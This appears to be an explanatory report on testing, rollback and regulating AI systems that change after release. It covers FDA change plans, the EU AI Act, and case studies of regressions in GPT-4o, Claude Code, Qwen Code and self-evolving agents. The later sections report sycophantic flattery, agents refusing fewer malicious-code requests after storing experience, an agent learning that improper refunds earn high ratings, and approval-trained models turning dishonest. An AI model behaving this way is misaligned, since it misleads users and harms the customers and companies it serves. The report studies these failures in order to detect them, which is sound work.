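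Such procedures are uncommon in research and do not always work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. In the simulated robot study by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

After a rollback, a system that learns can also bring back the fault by learning from the same bad data again. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore block retraining for a time. If corrupted data caused the problem, the block lasts until the data recover or a long time limit expires. If the new model was merely worse, a severe decline can end the block early. On one additional data stream, this let the system resume learning where a single fixed waiting period did not. But on the stream they designed to show the value of rollback after corruption, their method did worse than policies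 that kept retraining.

Rollback also doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. Restoring the invoice agent's 8:50 version at noon doesn't recover the 9:30 payment to the fraudster. The restored agent has no memory of anything since 8:50, so it may also pay that morning's legitimate invoices again. *ACRFence* (2026) looked at 12 frameworks for building agents and found none that guarantees each tool call takes effect exactly once. A log of completed payments, stored outside the agent's memory and checked before every payment, would prevent the duplicates.

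The operator can compensate for some actions, for example by asking for a refund or sending a correction, but others are final. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a file doesn't undo its disclosure. The recovery methods reviewed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also leave the operator to reconcile whatever has already reached outside services. Actions that nobody can reverse are the best ones to hold, however long the delay.

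Memories also spread between agents. By noon, a purchasing agent may have copied the false note about the fraudster's account, and restoring the invoice agent's memory won't change that copy. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records it was based on, so that an operator who finds a bad record can list the actions to correct. Linking copied notes to their originals in the same way would show which other agents need repair.

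Rollback discards good learning along with the bad. If the operator discovers at 17:00 that the 9:00 rewrite was false and restores the 8:50 version, the agent also loses the 48 later rewrites. Deleting only the false note would keep them, but some may depend on it, such as a summary that lists the fraudster among the company's regular suppliers. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in a task but keeps a record of what it learned from the failed attempt. An operator could similarly save the day's notes and resubmit them to the gate as new updates, starting with those that never mention the bad account.

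## When do regulators let a system keep changing without a new approval?

For medical devices and some other products, the law requires approval before the system goes live, and that approval covers the version assessed. If every significant update needed a new approval, a system that changes weekly could never use most of its updates, but if none did, the approval would soon describe software that nobody runs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues called this the "update problem" in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019). The United States and the European Union have since chosen similar solutions, in which the developer describes future changes in advance and the first approval covers them too.

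### A triage model that changes every Sunday

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Software in ten hospitals estimates the probability that an adult arriving in the emergency department will need intensive care within a day. Patients at 15% or more go to the front of the queue. The neural network stays fixed, but every Sunday a program recalibrates its estimates using recent outcomes. It does this by multiplying the odds by a factor *k*:

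*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) = *k* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

*p* is the network's original estimate and *q* is the one the hospital sees. If *k* is 1, the two are equal. If *k* falls to 0.7, an estimate of 20% becomes 14.9%, and the patient loses priority. Updating *k* alone can therefore change which patients get priority.

### The American change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many medical devices before they go on sale, including some software. Manufacturers normally have to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can instead include a predetermined change control plan in their application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

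FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for AI software should contain. FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
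- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes might improve accuracy through retraining, add compatible equipment, or adapt the device to a subgroup of its existing patients, but the device has to keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often updates will happen, whether they will be released automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

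For the triage model, the description might allow one new *k* a week, the same for all ten hospitals and between 0.8 and 1.25. At the lower limit, an estimate of 20% becomes 16.7%, so the patient keeps priority. The limits have to apply to the total change since authorisation. If they applied to each week's change instead, two weekly reductions of 20% would bring *k* to 0.64 and the same patient's estimate to 13.8%.

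The impact assessment should also cover how changes affect one another, because each might pass its own test and still do harm in combination with another. Suppose the plan lets hospitals install a new make of oxygen sensor that reads slightly low. The network would overestimate the risk for patients measured with it, and the Sunday program would lower *k* to compensate. But the hospitals share *k*, so patients measured with the old sensor would get estimates that are too low.

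### What the protocol fixes in advance

FDA wants the manufacturer to keep test data away from the people and programs that develop the model. The test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. The protocol also has to set the reference standard, which is how the manufacturer decides the right answer for each patient.

The triage model's manufacturer could calculate *k* from outcomes at six hospitals and test it at the other four. If each hospital sees 1,000 emergency patients a week and 3% of them need intensive care, the four test hospitals see 120 such patients a week. Under the earlier formula for a known success rate, one week of patients is enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, but detecting a fall to 87% would take nearly eight weeks. The protocol therefore also needs a slower test for smaller losses.

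Reusing old patients would provide more cases, but the verdicts would gradually leak information about them. FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent this. A suite that gives 52 visible verdicts in a year needs about 9,050 cases at a tolerance of 5 points, using the counting formula from the section on reused tests and the same permitted risk as before.

The protocol must also state the measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria before the manufacturer sees any results. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which helps prevent bio-creep. It also asks how the manufacturer will ensure that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, does not cause an unacceptable loss in another.

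A similar safeguard applies when a company seeks authorisation by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the company has to compare its own with the version that FDA authorised before those changes. It can use the modified version for comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not implement the update. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted results file. This exception is reasonable, but manufacturers could easily abuse it if "bad luck" counted as a cause. FDA is less definite about updates that pass and then cause problems. It asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for rolling them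 back, "if applicable".

### Automatic updates

FDA distinguishes automatic updates, which software installs by itself, from manual updates, which involve some human action or decision. The update to *k* is automatic if the Sunday program tests and releases the new value on its own, and manual if an engineer reads the results and approves the release.

The FDA will consider plans with automatic updates, and its guidance mentions devices that adapt continuously. But the agency describes such devices as more complex, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for the updates, and recommends that they discuss these devices with it before applying. The range for *k* is one such boundary. A boundary is easier to set for one number than for the millions of weights in a neural network, because a small change to the weights can have large effects on a few patients.

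The manufacturer should also explain how it will tell users about updates, monitor performance and track harm from different versions. FDA asks whether users will be able to decline an update. If one hospital declined, the manufacturer would have to keep monitoring an old version alongside the new one.

### Inside and outside a plan

One of the six hypothetical devices in FDA's guidance monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets these conditions can go live without a new application.

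In another scenario, the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan includes no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again even though the monitor has clearly improved.

A change listed in the plan can also require a new application because of how the manufacturer carried it out. In FDA's ventilator example, the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition. The manufacturer retrains the model but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application.

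An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides medical staff while they take ultrasound images of the heart. FDA authorised it in February 2020. FDA's 2021 action plan for medical AI highlighted it partly because its manufacturer had used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. The authorisation came almost three years before the law gave such plans an explicit basis.

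### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers many fields besides medicine. Systems it classes as "high-risk", such as those for emergency patient triage, must meet requirements that include accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Before release, the provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

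Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned change that does neither needs no new assessment.

Article 43(4) also covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. This resembles FDA's plan, but the Act contains nothing as detailed as FDA's recommendations on separate test sites or failed updates. It does require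 providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds defined beforehand.

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and mitigate any loops that remain.

The triage model could easily create one. Suppose it gives 100 patients an estimate of 20%, and 20 of them would need intensive care if they waited their turn. Because they go to the front of the queue, they are treated promptly, and 8 of those 20 avoid intensive care. The Sunday program would count only the other 12. If it fitted *k* to these 100 patients alone, *k* would fall to about 0.55 and their estimates to 12%. Similar patients would lose priority the following week, and the preventable cases would return. The limit of 0.8 would keep these patients at the front, but their estimates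 would still be wrong. A better remedy would account for who had received early treatment.

Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. For the triage model, this means finding out what happened to patients it placed further back in the queue, as well as those it put at the front.

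None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws.

### Which updates would go live?

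The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the triage model, assuming that both were in force and that the manufacturer described the weekly recalibration in its American plan and its European documentation.

| Update | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly *k* that is within the limits and passes its tests | Goes live without a new application | Goes live without a new assessment |
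| A weekly *k* that fails its sensitivity test | Stays out, and the manufacturer records the failure | Falls outside the described change, and needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
| A weekly *k* tested against a different definition of "needed intensive care" | Probably needs a new application | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
| Retraining of the whole network | Needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Needs a new assessment if it affects compliance |
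| Use on children | Needs a new application | Needs a new assessment, because the intended purpose changes |
| A new font that is just as easy to read | Goes live, with a record of the change | Goes live |

The two regimes treat most of these updates the same way but differ in who judges the plan. FDA reviews the American plan and can authorise the device without the plan if it has unresolved faults. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including emergency triage, so the manufacturer could approve its own description of future changes. If the triage model also counts as a medical device, it falls under European medical device law as well, which has separate rules about changes and usually involves an outside assessor.

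Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. A hospital that retrained the triage network on its own patients' data could therefore become responsible for the new assessment.

### The case for advance approval

The main argument for approving changes in advance is speed. If each review of the triage model took three months, and the manufacturer had to wait for one decision before submitting the next update, it could release only four updates a year instead of 52. Each would be based on outcomes at least three months old. The National Law Review describes repeated adjustment as inherent to AI software, and FDA argues that a plan will often be the least burdensome way to allow it while keeping devices safe and effective.

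Delay can harm patients as well as manufacturers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to a later FDA paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated regulation could hold back useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers and AI developers, so it has an interest in fewer obstacles. But the simulations by Feng and colleagues also showed that cautious approval can leave patients with less accurate software while good updates wait.

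Besides saving time, advance approval requires the manufacturer to choose its pass mark before it knows which updates will pass. Without a plan, a manufacturer whose update fell just short could argue that the pass mark had always been too strict.

### The case against it

A plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw. If a new respiratory disease made emergency patients much sicker, the triage model might need a *k* of 1.6, but its plan allows at most 1.25. The manufacturer would have to apply for a new plan just when hospitals most needed the correction. Wider limits would avoid this delay but also let through more bad updates in ordinary weeks.

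The patients can also change while the software stays the same. Babic and colleagues therefore argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on planning future changes to the algorithm. In later guidance, FDA moves partly in this direction by expecting manufacturers to monitor devices as they change, but it still bases permission to update on a list of planned changes.

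The other weakness is that the manufacturer runs the tests. FDA assesses the methods once, but the manufacturer keeps the evidence for each update in its own records and does not submit it. FDA says it does not intend to review the adequacy of those updates again when the manufacturer next applies. A manufacturer that wants to release an update has a reason to interpret unclear results generously, and nobody outside the company has to see those results before the release.

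Legal penalties and compulsory records discourage this, but they work mainly after the fact. An independent body could offer stronger protection by keeping the test data, running the agreed tests and giving the manufacturer only the verdict. For a weekly update, this could be automatic and take minutes. But someone would have to pay for a steady supply of new patient data, and the independent body would need its own protection against leaks.

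### When the manufacturer cannot list the changes

Advance approval is hardest to apply to devices built on generative AI, such as a chatbot that advises patients. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such a device can change through its model, prompts, document retrieval, safeguards or user interface. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that the manufacturer often rents the underlying model, which the supplier may update after the device has gone on sale. The manufacturer can specify a range for *k* in advance, but it can't describe a model that the supplier hasn't built yet.

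On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for views on how to regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. Its discussion paper includes the possible step of monitoring the supplier's model as well as the finished device, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq reports that FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

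That would allow faster change, but it would rely on monitoring to find faults quickly. A hospital learns within a day whether a triage patient needed intensive care, but it may never learn that a chatbot wrongly reassured somebody who then stayed at home.

FDA is also exploring an assessment modelled on how doctors are trained and examined. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The device first takes standard tests of its clinical knowledge, communication and safety. The manufacturer then provides evidence that the device works in realistic conditions, for example from a shadow deployment or conversations with actors playing patients.

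The first stage could in principle be repeated after every update, no matter who made the update, so the manufacturer would not have to predict the changes. But a device can become almost a different device overnight when its supplier replaces the model, which doesn't usually happen to a doctor who has passed an examination. Passing the standard tests again would not show that the evidence from realistic conditions still applied.

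The paper sets no rules. Comments on it closed on 19 October 2026, and Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the agency's goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In the meantime, a manufacturer can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and test any replacement before switching.

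## What have tests caught and missed when real systems changed?

A change plan protects people only if its tests catch harmful updates. OpenAI, Anthropic and several research groups have described some updates in enough detail to show what the tests caught and missed.

When a harmful update reaches users, testing has usually failed in one of three ways. Nobody tested the property that got worse (a missing test), a test covered it but couldn't detect the change (an insensitive test), or somebody noticed the problem and the developer released the update anyway (an ignored result). Adding a test case helps with the first problem but not the third.

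### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

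OpenAI checked the combined model in four ways before the release:

- Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

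No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but OpenAI had not yet added their work to the process. A few testers felt vaguely uneasy, but the test results were favorable, and OpenAI relied on the results.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI edited the model's system prompt to reduce it. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was a useful stopgap because it took effect faster than a full rollback.

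The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. People often like being agreed with, and the update had trained the model partly on what people liked, so the test had the same bias that caused the problem. Including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment that makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. Four open models trained on conversations that had satisfied users became more dishonest when the users had biased preferences than when the users were normal. The experiment measured dishonesty under pressure, not flattery, but training on users' approval worsened behaviour in a similar way.

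OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment. It did not publish the withdrawn version's score on a sycophancy test, so it isn't certain such a test would have stopped the release. The decision to overrule the testers may also have been more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. They were right this time, but if they feel uneasy about half of all updates, giving them a veto would block many good ones. A developer could find out how often testers' objections are right by recording each one and what happened after the release.

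### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. The API was unaffected, so a customer monitoring the model through it with the methods described earlier would have found nothing wrong.

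On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, with much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff and explained it in a message inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

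Here the tests found the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. An offline test can measure quality and speed, but not how much of one people would give up for the other. An A/B test of the two defaults might have answered that question, because users' preferences are a reasonable guide to how long they will wait, even though they were a poor guide to whether GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

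The second change, on 26 March, affected sessions resumed after more than an hour's break. The program should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage allowances faster, because its servers could no longer reuse stored work.

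This change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. A test that simulated the break would still have missed the bug if the test sent only one message afterwards, because the first deletion was intentional and only the later ones were errors. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing the change.

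Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This suggests that better AI testers will catch more such faults, but Anthropic didn't report how often the newer reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. Opus 4.7 also wasn't released until 16 April, six days after the fix.

The third change was a real case of the "keep answers short" edit from the first section. To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic told Claude Code to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the instruction on 16 April, after several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus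 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

If the figure means 3 percentage points, detecting a drop that small usually takes hundreds of trials. A single bad result among many tests can also be due to chance, although a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

At least one of the three changes was live on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own use of the product reproduced the faults. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic credits users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

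InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* states that internal evaluations caught none of the three changes. This overstates the failure, since Anthropic reports that its tests had measured a slight loss from the first change. InfoQ also describes an audit by a user, Stella Laurenzo, of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported are consistent with it.

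Like the behavioural fingerprints in *AgentAssay*, her method needs no answer key. A program that tracked how often the agent read files before editing them might have triggered a fuller test weeks earlier.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as customers. That last step takes little effort and would have removed one of the differences that can hide a bug from the developers.

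### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Programmers often blame the model when a coding agent gets worse, even if only the harness has changed. To measure the harness's effect separately, researchers in a July 2026 study ran one open Qwen model on their own server and varied only the release of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding harness. They tested 35 successive releases on the same 50 real software bugs, twice per bug, for 3,500 runs. A fix counted only if it passed the software project's tests.

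The newer releases used many more tokens per task without fixing clearly more bugs. The first nine averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, roughly 70% more. The share of bugs fixed averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend.

Two releases stood out:

| Release | Tokens per task before | Tokens per task after | Increase | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
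| 0.1.5 | 216,600 | 329,900 | 52% | 26% before and after |
| 0.3.0 | 259,000 | 599,600 | 131% | 26% before, 33% after |

The researchers elsewhere give these increases as 139% and 182%, without explaining the difference. The smaller percentages match their token counts, so they are safer to use. The increases were large on either set of figures, and both releases had passed every automated check in the project.

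Release 0.1.5 came out one day after its predecessor. Its developers had rewritten the tools for searching code and changed how the harness presented tool results to the model. Each piece of code passed its tests, but the agent's average rose from 7.3 tool calls per task to 10.6. The public repository had more than 300 unit, integration and end-to-end tests, but none ran the agent on representative coding tasks or set a limit on tokens. Alibaba may have run other tests privately.

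Release 0.3.0 is less clearly a regression. It used more than twice as many tokens, but the share of bugs fixed rose by 7 percentage points. A gate with a strict token budget would have blocked it, even though some customers would gladly have paid the extra cost.

The 7-point gain could be due to chance. The two runs of the same task under the same release gave different results 12.3% of the time. That implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release's success rate, so two releases have to differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Chance alone would spread 35 equally good releases over about 10 points. The observed spread of 16 points suggests that some releases really were better than others, but the results aren't precise enough to identify them reliably. The rise in token use is much more certain, because it continued over many releases and appeared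 in both sets of runs.

The developers had no such test, probably because it would take so much time and so many tokens. At the study's limit of 10 minutes per task, 100 runs done one after another could take up to 16 hours and 40 minutes. Qwen Code averaged 10 releases a week, including preview builds, or about one every 17 hours. Running the tasks in parallel would shorten the test but use just as many tokens. A smaller first step would be to run a few tasks and check only token use, since a 52% increase should show up in far fewer runs than a small change in the success rate.

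### Agents that learned to refuse less

The best evidence on agents that change themselves comes from laboratories. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's safety changes when it improves itself and nobody attacks it, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They call harmful changes that arise this way "misevolution".

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the 480-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder worked on real software problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it learned. When asked to write malicious code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests before it had any memory and 54.4% with the stored strategies. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with stored strategies, the agent apparently neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted.

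A change this large is easy to detect. Given 20 such requests, the original agent would usually refuse all 20 and the changed one about 11. But a test suite can detect the change only if it includes harmful requests, and a team that tested only how well the agent programs could easily leave them out. Shao and colleagues measured safety only before and after the three rounds, so nobody knows in which round the refusal rate fell.

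In their experiment, an automatic optimiser revised a coding system's workflow over 20 iterations, and the researchers kept the version with the best programming score. A gate based on that score would have promoted this version, even though its refusal rate on harmful requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. This looked harmless, but the combining step favoured detailed answers. When the request was for malware, it favoured code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

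Shao and colleagues also ran a safety benchmark every 10 steps while two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained themselves for 200 steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually, and only a comparison with the original model reliably reveals that kind of drift.

An agent with a memory handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and answered 10 test queries after every 10 rounds. Its safety results were stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that after round 50 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The scheduled test caught the collapse, but the agent could have granted bad refunds for several rounds before the test ran. With only 10 queries, each answer changes the result by 10 percentage points, so the test might also have missed a smaller, earlier decline.

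Repairs only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Extra safety training raised a self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, also below its starting point. Removing the memory worked better. In 40 cases with misleading memories written by the researchers, seven leading models often chose actions that had earned good ratings in the past but harmed the customer or the company. Without the memories, none of the models did so. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that attacks succeeded much less often without the altered memory. When a memory update fails its safety tests, rolling it back is therefore a better first response than adding a warning to the prompt.

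#### Newer models and harmless experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, collected experience only from harmless web or household tasks. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks. The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, although the models' weights never changed.

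The experiment by Shao and colleagues had left open whether the lessons themselves did the damage or whether any long addition to the prompt would have done so. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the stored experience with longer instructions of the same length. The table gives the attack success rate on browser tasks for agents that updated their memory as they worked:

| Model | Before | With stored experience | With longer instructions instead |
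|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the memories was mainly responsible. The memories described how to carry out tasks but not when to refuse, which seems to have made the agents more ready to act.

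Some of the rise is less worrying because, in some cases that went from safe to unsafe, the memory had only taught the agent to format its actions correctly, which let it finish a harmful task it had previously failed at. This explained up to 17% of the browser cases and between 18% and 39% of the household ones, depending on the model. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the agent's willingness to do a harmful task and its ability to finish it, so an operator should record refusals separately.

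The results also show that a small safety suite can miss small changes. By the earlier formula for two measured rates, reliably detecting Claude's rise from 17% to 22% would take about 1,070 trials per version. An operator who used only Claude and ran 100 trials would probably dismiss the rise as noise. The rise is convincing here because every other model changed in the same direction.

Zhao and colleagues tested the agents every 20 steps. The attack success rate rose sharply early and stayed high, and in household tasks it did not return to its starting level for any model. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. An operator who turns on an agent's memory should therefore test often at the start and keep testing. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too, so the test suite needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

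### Updates that a gate stopped

*AgentDevel*, the holding design from the section on untested changes, offers a documented case of an automated gate rejecting bad updates. In one experiment, the program proposed 11 successive updates to an agent that uses software tools. The gate compared each candidate with the current version case by case, and accepted 8 and rejected 3:

| Candidates | Cases fixed | Cases broken |
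|---|---|---|
| 8 accepted, in total | 142 | 25 |
| Third candidate, rejected | 42 | 28 |
| Seventh candidate, rejected | 9 | 15 |
| Eleventh candidate, rejected | 2 | 3 |

The third candidate fixed 14 more cases than it broke, so it would have passed a gate based only on the overall score. But it would have broken more cases than all eight accepted updates combined. Only 41% of its fixes were for the kind of failure it was meant to address, compared with at least 74% for the accepted candidates, which suggests that much of its effect was accidental.

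The gate also blocked a total of 53 fixes in the three rejected candidates, although later candidates may have recovered some. Rejecting the eleventh candidate may not have prevented a real regression, because a difference of one case could easily have come from running the same agent again.

*AgentDevel* reports a second experiment, on web tasks, with the gate removed. Regressions rose from 18 to 95, and four releases exceeded the limit on regressions, compared with none with the gate. This difference is partly by design, since the gate is meant to reject such releases. On new tasks, the final version scored 35.0% without the gate and 34.2% with it, so the gate protected cases that already worked but didn't improve the overall score.

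This was a laboratory experiment by one researcher. Companies rarely publish comparable cases from their products, because they don't have to explain an update that never reached users. Cursor, for example, has described its release gate but not how many versions the gate has stopped. If a developer's tests stop 9 of 10 harmful updates, outsiders see only the one that got through. Published incidents therefore overrepresent misses, and nobody can use them to estimate how often tests fail.

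### Missing, insensitive or ignored?

The published cases are mainly useful for showing why tests fail, although some fit more than one description. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and overruled the people who sensed that something was wrong. Anthropic knew about the loss from lowering Claude Code's reasoning effort but thought the shorter waits were worth it, so "ignored" is a little harsh for that case. The bug in resumed sessions counts as a case of a missing test because the program's many tests evidently didn't recreate the conditions in which the bug appeared.

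| Update | What testing showed beforehand | How the problem came to light | Where testing failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Good offline and A/B results, doubts among expert testers | Users' feedback and usage data after release | Missing test, ignored doubts |
| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort, 34 days | A slight loss of quality | Users' complaints | Ignored result |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning, 15 days | No fault in reviews or software tests | Users' reports, then more than a week of investigation | Missing test |
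| Claude Code: shorter answers, 4 days | No regression in several weeks | A broader test suite during the investigation | Insensitive test |
| Qwen Code 0.1.5 | All automated checks passed | Researchers measured token use later | Missing test |
| Coding agent with three rounds of memory | Laboratory experiment, no release | A safety benchmark before and after | The test caught it |
| *AgentDevel*, third candidate | 42 cases fixed, 28 broken | The gate's case-by-case comparison | The test caught it |

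## Which failures escape even when every change is tested?

A better test suite could have caught most of the failures in the previous section. Other failures would escape even a good suite that ran after every update and compared each version with the approved one to catch slow drift. Some failures are too rare to turn up in a sample, and some appear only after a long history. A system can also behave differently under test, or get worse in a way that nobody thought to measure.

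### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that fits the result is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

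*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | up to 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | up to 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real number may be zero. They hold only if the test cases are a random sample of real use, which hand-written suites rarely are.

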